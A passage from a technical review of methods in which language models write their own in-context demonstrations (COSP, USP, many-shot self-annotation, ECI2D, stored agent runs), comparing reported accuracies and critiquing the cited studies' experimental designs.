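| PaLM-540B | 80.3% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

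COSP did about as well as human-written demonstrations. It helped most with the two weaker models, with which Auto-CoT was unreliable. On MultiArith, Auto-CoT lowered PaLM-62B's accuracy from 67.2% to 9.4%, although it raised PaLM-540B's from 95.2% to 99.0%. Wan and colleagues conclude that wrong demonstrations do little harm to large models on easy tasks, but often do harm in other cases. This limits the claim in the Auto-CoT paper that one or two mistakes don't matter.

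COSP did worse than zero-shot prompting only once, with GPT-3 on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 10.2% to 8.7%. When a model gets nine out of ten questions wrong, agreement among its answers is weak evidence that an answer is right. Giving GPT-3 five labelled examples in the first step made agreement a useful signal again.

Agreement is also a weak signal when there are few possible answers. If a model answers each yes-or-no question seven times by guessing at random, all seven answers will match on one question in 64, on average. Among 600 questions, that is about nine, which is more than COSP needs to fill its prompt.

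### Other measures of confidence

Repeated answers to a summarization task will almost never match word for word, so COSP can't be used there. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*, extended the idea to other tasks with a method called USP, which uses 64 unlabelled questions and one of three scores:

- For classification, USP reads the model's probabilities for the labels from a single call and prefers questions where one label clearly dominates. It also picks examples for every label, because a model may be more confident about some labels than others.
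- For short answers, it uses the same entropy as COSP, over six answers.
- For long outputs, it measures how much the wording of six outputs overlaps. It discards outputs with unusually high overlap, because models sometimes continue a text very confidently when they should be summarizing it.

To find out how much the selection adds, they also tested self-written examples chosen at random from the same 64 questions.

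| Tasks and model | Zero-shot | Random self-written | USP | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classification tasks, PaLM-540B | 68.2% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 short-answer tasks, PaLM-540B | 52.4% | 58.9% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 2-M | 49.5% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 60.4% |

Randomly chosen examples account for more than half of USP's gain in every row, and selection adds only 1.3 to 2.2 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, labelled examples still score far higher.

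Selection had a much larger effect on WikiLingua, one of the two summarization datasets. The score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, was 20.1 without an example, 21.2 with a random self-written one and 30.5 with one that USP selected. These prompts had room for only one example, so no others could make up for a bad choice. On the other dataset, XSum, the selected example raised the score by less than one point.

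### Hundreds of examples

COSP and USP put at most five examples in the prompt. Gu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations*, tested whether a confidence check also works for hundreds or thousands. An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025), describes the procedure:

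1. Give the model up to 16 labelled examples and have it answer a large pool of unlabelled questions, up to 5,000 for classification.
2. With each answer, have it state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
3. Set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these numbers and discard every answer below it.
4. Sample demonstrations from the rest and add them to the labelled examples.

Some prompts contained 1,000 or 2,000 of the 5,000 answers, more than the 500 in a strict top tenth. Presumably many answers tied at the threshold because they had the same stated confidence.

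Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 16 datasets. Classification accuracy typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 self-written demonstrations, and the quality of translation into languages such as Fijian and Sardinian peaked at 100 to 200. Adding more beyond the peak made the results worse, while adding more correctly labelled demonstrations continued to improve them. Prompt length alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the growing number of wrong demonstrations.

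With the filter, the method beat the labelled examples alone on every dataset except one, where it tied, but without the filter it did worse than the labelled examples in 20 of 32 combinations of dataset and model.

The average gain over the labelled examples was 9.94% in relative terms, meaning that a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as a gain of 10%. With no labelled examples, GPT-4o-mini gained an average of 11.36% over zero-shot prompting, but the average would be 7.9% without one dataset, Date Understanding, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. Gu and colleagues report results for the best number of demonstrations on each dataset, apparently chosen using the test questions, which makes the gains look larger than they would be in practice.

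They also tried answering the pool of questions in batches, so that confident answers from earlier batches could serve as demonstrations for later ones. This improved results on classification tasks by up to 6.8%, or 5 points in the best case. At least half of each batch had to be chosen for variety. When they chose only questions similar to those already answered, the demonstrations became too uniform and biased the model's answers.

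Reasoning tasks don't show the same steady improvement. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, adding more worked solutions from a dataset often lowered the accuracy of ordinary models, even one with 70 billion parameters, and helped mainly models trained for long reasoning. As the number of demonstrations grew, their order mattered more on reasoning tasks and less on classification tasks.

### Known correct answers

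If a dataset has correct answers but no worked solutions, the model can write the solutions and a script can check the results. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) called this reinforced in-context learning:

1. For each training question, have the model write several rationales, each with an answer.
2. Compare each answer with the known one and discard the rationales that got it wrong.
3. Use the remaining questions and rationales as demonstrations.

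*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that this method beat ordinary in-context learning in the original experiments, across a wide range of demonstration counts. Later results were more mixed. Ye and colleagues found gains on most sets of word problems, but *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, found a 19-point loss for one model on competition mathematics.

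Gu and colleagues compared this check with their confidence filter on five reasoning datasets, using GPT-4o-mini. The datasets included GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveBench Math, which contains recent competition problems.

| Dataset | Confidence filter | Known answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| LiveBench Math | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 90.0% | 93.0% |
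| Geometric Shapes | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Date Understanding | 79.0% | 89.0% |

Checking against known answers did at least as well on all five test sets, as expected. The size of the gaps is uncertain because four of the sets had only 99 or 100 questions. The 79.0% score on Date Understanding is also uncertain, because the paper reports two other scores, 65.0% and 42.0%, for the same method, model and dataset.

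Writing several rationales per question is wasteful if most of them are wrong. The *Cheat Sheet* paper instead gives the model the correct answer and has it write an explanation, so one call per question is usually enough. But because the model is given the answer, a rationale that reaches it is little evidence that the steps are sound.

### Storing an agent's successful runs

Agents often work on tasks where success is easy to detect, because a database query returns the right rows or an object ends up in the right place. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used such signals to let an agent collect its own demonstrations:

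1. Start with a few human-written runs, between 4 and 18 depending on the benchmark.
2. Have the agent attempt a series of training tasks. At every step, it retrieves the stored runs most relevant to its current situation.
3. Store each successful run and discard the failures.

The experiments tested GPT-4o-mini on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), InterCode-SQL (database queries) and Wordcraft (combining elements to make new ones). They also included two ways of selecting among successful runs. In the first, five agents built separate databases, and at intervals a copy of the best database replaced the worst. The second kept only the most useful run for each training task.

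| Stored runs | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successful runs added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best databases copied | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Most useful run per task | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

On ALFWorld and Wordcraft, most of the improvement came from simply storing successful runs. The 16-point gain on ALFWorld is about the same as the gain from switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human-written runs. The full gain took 3,500 training tasks, but the score reached 84% after the first 100. Selection made a clear difference only on Wordcraft, where keeping the most useful runs added 8 points. Elsewhere it added 1 to 4 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 3.

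To measure usefulness, Sarukkai and colleagues looked at what happened when the agent retrieved a run τ during later tasks:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

Here oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is how often the agent retrieved τ during that task. A run that the agent retrieves mostly for easy tasks will get a high Q even if it isn't especially useful. Comparing only runs of the same training task reduces this problem, because the agent tends to retrieve those runs in similar situations.

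Some successful runs had a low Q and led to failures when the agent reused them. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that a run can succeed despite some bad decisions, which a later run may repeat in a situation where they matter.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The same can happen with written solutions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which the model set up a completely wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line gave the correct answer, x = 73. In another, the model listed the wrong numbers, but their squares happened to have the same sum as the squares of the right numbers.

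How often a wrong rationale passes the check depends on the type of question. If the answer is a free-form number, a wrong rationale is unlikely to reach it by chance. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a model that guesses at random has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of being right at least once in five attempts. Sampling more rationales therefore produces more correct demonstrations, but also more that reach the right answer by chance through wrong reasoning.

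A mistake in a solution doesn't always invalidate it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a right answer and at least one reasoning error. In 8 of them, the error was in an exploratory step or the model corrected it before the conclusion. In 7 it was in a side remark, and in 7 it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the conclusion. The other 2 had no valid argument for the answer.

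Ye and colleagues raise a more general objection, that a model may settle on an answer first, perhaps from memory, and then write a rationale to justify it. With x for the question, r for the rationale and y for the answer, the two cases are

- reasoning first: P(x, r, y) = P(x) P(r | x) P(y | r)
- answer first: P(x, r, y) = P(x) P(y | x) P(r | x, y)

Any joint distribution over questions x, rationales r and answers y can be factored so that the answer comes before the rationale. So even a perfect record of all three can't rule out that the answer came first. Testing this requires an intervention, for example changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

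### ECI2D: trying the method on other questions

Suppose a problem asks how many pens there are in 2 boxes of 2, and a rationale adds 2 + 2. It gets the right answer, 4, but for 3 boxes of 5 the same method gives 8, not 15. Ye and colleagues base their check on this kind of failure. They call it Executable Causal Intervention for Demonstrations Distillation (ECI2D), and for mathematics it works as follows:

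1. The model writes a rationale and a matching Python program for a training question. If the answer is wrong, ECI2D discards them.
2. An embedding search finds 15 similar training questions, and the model picks three that have the same structure.
3. For each of the three, the model inserts the new numbers into the program without changing its logic, and a computer runs it.
4. The example stays only if the program gives the right answer to all three.
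5. For each test question, the prompt contains the most similar of the remaining examples, with both rationale and program. The model answers in words and doesn't run any code.

In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the program computes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. In a similar question, a farm produces 40 gallons of milk, keeps 5, gives 10 to calves and sells the rest at $3 a gallon. The same program should give (40 − 5 − 10) × 3 = 75. But when the model adapted it, it multiplied the 5 and 10 gallons by the price instead of the gallons sold, and got 40 − 15 − 30 = −5. ECI2D would reject the duck example because of this error, even though the example's reasoning is sound.

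The check shows whether the method works on other questions, not whether the rationale produced the model's answer. Whether the method works elsewhere is probably more relevant for a demonstration. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a rationale to be faithful.

ECI2D was tested on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The hardest version of GSM-Symbolic also adds two clauses to each problem. The middle column of the table shows results for a method that checks only the answers but, like ECI2D, adds programs to the demonstrations.

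| Model and test set | Known answers | Known answers, with programs | ECI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.58% | 84.93% | 91.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest GSM-Symbolic | 58.12% | 62.10% | 65.28% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 81.88% | 73.41% | 82.11% |
| Llama-3-8B, hardest GSM-Symbolic | 36.92% | 36.84% | 37.72% |

The gains on GSM8K, 0.16 and 0.23 points, are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Qwen2.5 gained 7.2 points on the hardest set, but part of that may come from the programs rather than the check. The check adds 3.2 points when both prompts include programs and 6.5 when neither does. For Llama-3, the check without programs made almost no difference on average across five sets of word problems.

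The gain also depends on the settings. When Ye and colleagues required success on five similar questions instead of three, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the hardest set fell to 56.32%, lower than with known answers alone. They attribute this to the pool of examples becoming less varied and shrinking from 4,239 to 2,417. The smaller size alone may not explain a 9-point drop, because in a separate test, cutting Llama-3's pool of examples with known answers from 6,427 to 3,913 lowered accuracy on the same set by only 1.7 points.

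With three similar questions, ECI2D kept 57% of Qwen2.5's training examples, compared with 93% when only the answer had to be right. It therefore rejected about 39% of the examples with right answers, many of which were probably sound. Human annotators disagreed with the model's choice of similar questions in 5.6% of cases, and the model made mistakes in about 3.5% of the adapted programs. If every such error leads to a rejection and the errors are independent, a sound example has a (0.944 × 0.965)³, or about 76%, chance of passing all three tests. Errors in the check could then account for more than half of the rejections.

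The examples that pass the check seem reliable. Annotators checked 500 of them and found no incorrect reasoning. Ye and colleagues don't report the same count for the rejected examples, so it isn't clear how many bad ones the check removed.

### Checked examples from the wrong dataset

Checking that an example is correct does not ensure that it suits the test question. On Date Understanding, Llama-3-8B scored 70.8% without demonstrations and 53.6% with demonstrations from DROP, even though their answers were known to be right. ECI2D raised the score to 62.8%, recovering about half of the loss.

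For commonsense questions, Ye and colleagues use a version of ECI2D in which the program can call the model for facts. On CommonsenseQA, this version raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to 82.6%, from 80.3% with known answers alone. On Ruin Names, again with demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, it raised the score from 43.6% to 47.2%, but the phrase alone scored higher, at 53.6%.

### What the checks require

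| Check | Data | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| COSP | Unlabelled questions | 14 answers per test question |
| USP | 64 unlabelled questions | 64 calls once for classification, at least 384 for other tasks |
| Confidence filter with many examples | Up to 5,000 unlabelled questions; 16 labelled examples in the main experiments | One call per unlabelled question, then very long prompts |
| Reinforced in-context learning | A correct answer for every training question | Several rationales per training question |
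| Stored agent runs | Training tasks with a success signal; a few human-written runs | Up to 3,500 training runs on ALFWorld, five times as many with selection |
| ECI2D | Correct answers, and several questions with the same structure | Writing a program, finding similar questions and adapting the program to three of them |

For ECI2D on GSM8K, running the 22,000 to 30,000 programs takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor, so nearly all of the computation is in the model calls that write and adapt them. Answering a test question then takes one call, as with ordinary demonstrations.

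All six checks start from a collection of questions or tasks. A model given only one test question could write similar questions, answer each several times and keep those with consistent answers. Wan and colleagues mention model-written questions as a possible source for USP but did not test this.

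## Whether the examples or the act of writing them brings the gain

Self-written examples could raise accuracy in at least four ways:

- They show a method that also solves the test question.
- They show the format of the task and its answers.
- Writing them brings relevant facts or formulas into the context.
- Any text before the answer helps, because it gives the model more tokens to compute with.

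If the examples help because they show a method or format, or because they state useful facts, they should help just as much when copied into a new prompt. If they help simply by adding text, random letters should work about as well.

Gwak and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from creating the examples and not from the examples themselves. They compared three conditions on the full GSM8K test set and 5,000 problems from MATH:

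1. **Zero-shot.** The prompt contains only the test question.
2. **Single call.** The prompt gives the test question, asks for one similar problem with its answer, and then asks for the answer to the test question.
3. **New prompt.** A first call writes a similar problem and its answer. A new prompt then presents them as an example, followed by the test question.

| Model | GSM8K: zero-shot | GSM8K: single call | GSM8K: new prompt | MATH: zero-shot | MATH: single call | MATH: new prompt |
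|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 57.9% | 49.1% | 33.3% | 39.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 34.4% | 38.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 35.2% | 33.6% | 25.3% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 16.5% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 9.9% |

The single call did best for every model on both datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Some individual gaps are small, such as the 1.6 points for Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, but that gap was 7.0 points with two examples and 5.8 with four.

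The MATH results don't support the claim that the examples themselves are nearly useless. In a new prompt, the example still gave about two thirds of the single call's gain for GPT-4.1, and about half for Gemini and the two Llama models. GPT-4o, which Gwak and colleagues use to illustrate their claim, is the only model the example didn't help on MATH.

### What can differ between the two versions

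In one sense, the act of writing an example can't matter, because the model would continue the same way if a program had pasted the same example into the same place, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Any effect of writing must therefore come from the text it leaves in the context. The single call's context differs from the new prompt in three ways. The test question comes before the example, and the context still contains the request to create a problem and anything else the model wrote.

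### Very low scores and hidden working

GPT-4.1 scored only 48.8% on GSM8K, far below what it can normally do, because the prompts ask for only the answer, "without any solution". The created problem also comes with just a final answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports similar drops when models have to answer directly. On GSM8K, GPT-4o fell from 95.8% with chain of thought to 58.8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash from 91.4% to 38.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 85.4% to 18.5%.

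The gap is so large that writing out the steps for even a few questions would distort the comparison. If GPT-4o did so for one in ten questions in the single call, and got 95.8% of those right, that alone would raise its score by about 4.6 points, almost exactly the gain that Gwak and colleagues found on GSM8K.

The single-call prompt allows this to some extent. It tells the model to "carefully analyze" the test question and doesn't rule out solving it until the second half of the prompt. Any analysis the model wrote would stay in the context, whereas the new prompt contains only the created problem and its answer.

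The one output that Gwak and colleagues print contains no such analysis. The test question was how many ways there are to put 5 distinguishable balls into 3 distinguishable boxes. The model wrote the same problem with 4 balls and 2 boxes, answered 16, and then correctly answered 243 to the test question. Gwak and colleagues don't report how long the outputs were, whether their length was limited, or how answers were extracted, so it is unclear how often other outputs contained intermediate steps.

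They also ran a version on MATH that allowed chain of thought.

| Model | Zero-shot | Single call | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4% | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.2% | 79.1% | 78.7% |

Writing an example adds little once the model can write out its steps. The single call then gains only about one point over zero-shot prompting, compared with 3 to 6 points when the model had to answer directly. For GPT-4o-mini, it still scores 3.7 points higher than the new prompt, mostly because the example in the new prompt lowered that model's accuracy.

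### Copied examples, random letters and stated reasons

In the main comparison, the two versions each wrote their own examples, so the examples could have differed in quality. To rule this out, Gwak and colleagues put GPT-4o's examples from the single call into a new prompt. GPT-4o then scored 52.2% on GSM8K and 33.7% on MATH, 2.4 and 4.2 points lower than in the single call. Better examples therefore can't explain most of the gap on MATH.

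In another test, the model had to copy out a finished example before answering. On MATH, this raised GPT-4o's score from 32.6% to 35.9% and Gemini's from 36.3% to 37.8%. Copying closed about two thirds of the gap for both models, even though it involves no invention. These results suggest that the position of the example matters more than the process of creating it, although Gwak and colleagues conclude that the creation process is the main factor.

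Another test replaced the created problem with 50 random letters. Llama-3.3-70B then scored 33.8% on GSM8K, compared with 32.7% zero-shot and 35.2% with a real example. These scores are too close to show whether the letters helped. Fifty letters are also shorter than most word problems, so this isn't a fair test of the effect of length.

Having the model state why it had created the problem had the largest effect. For Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 35.2% to 45.5% in the single call and from 33.6% to 41.6% in the new prompt. What the text contained therefore mattered more here than whether the model wrote it in the same call, since an example with a stated reason in a new prompt did better than one without a reason in a single call. The stated reason may name the concept that the test question needs, or even contain part of the solution.

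### The order of question and example

A model processes text in order, so its internal representation of an example can depend on the test question only if the question comes before the example.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, got around this limit by giving the whole prompt twice. Across seven models, this significantly improved 47 of 70 results and significantly worsened none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help. The effect was strongest when the position of the question mattered most. In one task, which lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition significantly improved only 5 of 28 results and significantly worsened one.

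Changing where demonstrations appear in the prompt can also do harm. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same five demonstrations from the very start of the prompt to after the question. On GSM8K, this reduced the share of improved predictions from 42% to 11% for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A test of whether writing examples helps therefore needs to keep their position the same.

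### Extra text without any content

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites experiments in which two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with meaningless filler text before the answer than when they answered directly.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested newer models on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The models had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the problem.

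| Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% |

Gwak and colleagues' experiment also included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and extra text alone probably doesn't explain these two models' gains. Repeating the problem five times didn't help GPT-4o and raised GPT-4.1's score by only 2.2 points. Hidden working or the content of the example is a more likely explanation for both models.

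The same experiment could easily mislead for the other two models in the table, because they gain about 6 points from counting. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect on small systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler helped between the question and the answer, but not before the question. It also helped when the model wrote it. Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

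### Why attention doesn't settle the matter

Gwak and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes a new one. They averaged these weights over all layers of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered the test question. The model gave more attention to the example in the single call and more to the test question in the new prompt. The difference was clear in the lower and upper layers but small in the middle ones. Gwak and colleagues take this as a sign that the single call makes the example more accessible to the model.

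Both differences in attention are highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁰), but this doesn't show that they change the answers. The order of the text could produce the same pattern, since in each version the model pays more attention to the part just before the answer. A token with a large attention weight may also contribute little if it carries no useful information.

Brauer and colleagues found a similar shift with text that has no content. In one layer of DeepSeek V3, attention from the answer to the question fell from 15.8% to 3–4% when dots separated the two, and the dots received 13–18%.

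They then tested whether the model's internal states at the dots affected its answer. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that added the same number to a different fact, and inserted the internal states from one question's dots at the dots of the other. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place when tokens were ranked by probability, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. A similar swap between the single call and the new prompt could show whether the model's internal states at the example affect its accuracy.

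### Separate calls when the model shows its work

Yasunaga and colleagues found that writing the examples and solving the question in separate calls worked about as well as doing both in one call. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches with GPT-3.5, which wrote out full solutions to the examples and the test question in both. With relevant examples, it scored 71.5% on GSM8K in a single output and 71.2% when the same kind of examples appeared in a new prompt. On MATH, the new prompt seems to do better, with 37.0% against 33.3%.

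However, the scores for the single output are averages over three samples of 500 questions, while those for the new prompt apparently come from one sample. The samples differ a lot in difficulty. With relevant examples in a single output, GPT-3.5 scored 37.4%, 29.0% and 33.6% on the three MATH samples. The new-prompt scores look most like those for the first sample, and if they do come from it, this is the fairer comparison:

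| Examples | GSM8K: single output | GSM8K: new prompt | MATH: single output | MATH: new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.8% | 71.2% | 37.4% | 37.0% |
| Not applicable | 76.6% | 73.8% | 42.2% | 39.8% |
| Random | 73.2% | 72.0% | 41.6% | 39.2% |

The single output scores higher in every row, but only by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Llama-2-70B instead scored 7 to 11 points higher on GSM8K with a new prompt, perhaps because this older model had trouble writing five examples and a solution in one output.

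The order of the text may be another reason the gap is so small for GPT-3.5. Qin and colleagues' single-output prompt has the model repeat the test question after the examples, so the question comes right before the solution in both versions. Gwak and colleagues' single-call prompt doesn't include this step.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with the complete text of the single call, up to the final answer, and change one thing at a time. The model would always answer the same questions and would be limited to a few tokens so that it couldn't add any working.

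| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Paste in the same example instead of having the model write it | The set-up, since the answers should stay the same |
| Delete everything the model wrote except the problem and its answer | Hidden working |
| Delete the request to create a problem | The wording of the prompt |
| Move the example before the test question | Order |
| Use an example of the same length written for another question | Relevant methods and facts, as opposed to format |
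| Replace the example with the same number of filler tokens | Extra text by itself |

The 5,000 MATH problems would be enough to detect fairly small effects. If two versions gave different results on 15% of them, or 750 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about √750 / 5,000, or 0.55 percentage points. A second run should allow chain of thought, because people normally use these models that way on maths problems.

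## How the gain depends on the strength of the model, and what it costs

Self-written examples help only if the model can write usable ones. Yasunaga and colleagues compared four older OpenAI models on GSM8K, listed here from weakest to strongest. The labelled examples are problems from the GSM8K training set with correct solutions.

| Model | Phrase only | Five fixed labelled examples | Five retrieved labelled examples | Self-written examples |
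|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| text-davinci-001 | 6% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| text-davinci-002 | 22% | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 54% | 57% | 61% |

Text-davinci-001 did better with retrieved examples, while text-davinci-003 did better with examples it wrote itself. Only the difference for text-davinci-003 is larger than the margin of error, and only barely. The prompt for the davinci models also included a demonstration of how to write examples, which GPT-3.5-turbo didn't need.

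Compared with the phrase alone, self-written examples added 0, 3, 26 and 11 points for these four models, and 2 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gain seems to be largest for models of medium strength. But the 26 points for text-davinci-002 are probably an overestimate, because Kojima and colleagues got 40.7% from that model with the phrase alone. With that baseline, the gain would be about 7 points.

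### Where weak models fail

Li and colleagues tested SEC with three models from the GPT-3.5 family and found that it did worse than human-written examples when the model was too weak. Part of the difficulty was getting the model to follow the request. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often wrote one example and stopped, or abandoned the required format at the second or third example. Li and colleagues therefore used one example with these two models and five with GPT-3.5-turbo, so the comparison between models also reflects the number of examples. GPT-3.5-turbo failed to produce well-formed examples with rationales for only 6 of the 5,000 MATH problems.

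In one paper, text-davinci-003 did better with examples it wrote itself than with labelled examples, but in another it had difficulty writing its own. The demonstration of how to write examples may explain much of the difference.

Yang and colleagues also tried Auto-ICL on weaker models, with these results:

| Model | Phrase only | Auto-CoT | Generated demonstrations and instruction | Instruction from dataset questions |
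|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 17.5% | 13.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 23.5% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 36.5% | 52.0% | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 52.5% | 59.3% | 56.4% | 50.0% |

They label the dataset AQUA, but that is probably a mistake. Guessing would score about 20% on AQUA, so a score of 3.5% is hard to explain. Without the phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 8.0%, which is close to the 10.4% that Kojima and colleagues report for it on GSM8K.

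Yang and colleagues conclude that Auto-ICL does worse than the phrase alone on less capable models. This holds for the instruction from dataset questions, which lowered the score of all four models. But generated context did clearly worse only with text-davinci-001, and its average is below the baseline only because of that result. A general instruction leaves the model to work out how each step applies to the question, which may be why it worked least well with the older models.

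Even a capable model can be weak at a particular task. Li and colleagues wrote 200 problems about adding three-digit numbers in base 5, which rarely appear in ordinary text. GPT-3.5 scored 19.0% with zero-shot chain of thought. With examples that included rationales, it scored 24.0% using SEC and 27.0% using human-written examples. Its best score, 28.0%, came from human-written examples that gave only the answers, but these scores are too close to rank most of the methods.

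### Less room for improvement

On stronger models, Yang and colleagues found mostly small gains and some losses.

| Dataset and model | Phrase only | Human-written demonstrations | Auto-CoT | Generated demonstrations and instruction | Instruction from dataset questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 91.5% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo | 90.7% | 83.0% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
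| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 91.3% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| AQUA, GPT-4 | 70.5% | 68.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| AQUA, GPT-4-Turbo | 73.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| AQUA, Llama-3-70B | 72.0% | 70.5% | 46.5% | 66.5% | 71.0% |

GPT-4's gain on GSM8K, from 91.5% to 93.5%, amounts to four questions out of 200. GPT-4-Turbo's loss on AQUA, from 73.0% to 66.0%, amounts to about 14 questions, which is close to the margin of error. Llama-3-70B's loss of 25.5 points with Auto-CoT is far too large to be due to chance.

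The GSM8K rows also show why self-written context seems to beat human-written demonstrations on strong models. With GPT-4-Turbo, self-written context scores 7 points above the demonstrations but slightly below the phrase alone. The demonstrations lowered accuracy, and self-written context mostly avoided that loss.

The averages that Yang and colleagues report for this comparison overstate the gain of generated context over the phrase, because they leave out some of the six models listed. The GSM8K averages omit GPT-4, and the AQUA averages omit both GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. On AQUA, the reported gain is 7.6 points, but it falls to 4.3 when all six models are included. On GSM8K, the gain with all six is 4.5 points, but most of that comes from GPT-3.5, whose baseline was unusually low. The other five models gained an average of 1.2 points.

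Text-ada-001, a much weaker model that solved almost nothing on GSM8K, oddly rose from 18.0% to 33.3% on AQUA with generated context. A score of 33.3% isn't possible with 200 answers, so some invalid responses, perhaps many, must be missing from the count.

A little arithmetic shows why strong models gain less. Let p be the share of questions the model solves without added context. Suppose the context fixes a share f of the questions it would have missed and breaks a share b of those it would have solved. Accuracy then changes by

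(1 − p)f − pb

If the context corrects 30% of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong, GPT-3.5, with p = 0.569 on GSM8K, loses the gain once the context also makes it miss about 23% of the questions it would otherwise solve. For GPT-4, with p = 0.915, 2.8% is enough. A rate of new errors that still leaves a weaker model with a gain can therefore cancel the gain in a stronger one.

The gain depends on how much room for improvement the task leaves, so a stronger model can gain more if the task is hard enough. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SEC raised accuracy on MATH over zero-shot chain of thought by 1.8 points with GPT-3.5 and by 9.3 points with GPT-4, which still got most of those problems wrong. Human-written examples helped GPT-4 about as much.

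### Demonstrations in newer models

Most of the recent evidence concerns demonstrations from a dataset or from a stronger model. It bears on self-written ones only indirectly.

Labelled examples didn't help most of the recent models that Cheng and colleagues tested on maths. Size doesn't fully explain which models benefited, since Llama-2-7B and the original Qwen-7B gained from examples, while the newer and smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned the necessary reasoning patterns in training, while older ones have to get them from the prompt.

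They also tested whether the usual examples were too simple by replacing them with solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These solutions generally worked better than the ordinary examples. In a few cases they also beat zero-shot prompting, such as when Qwen2.5-72B received six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. Overall, zero-shot prompting did about as well with a much shorter prompt.

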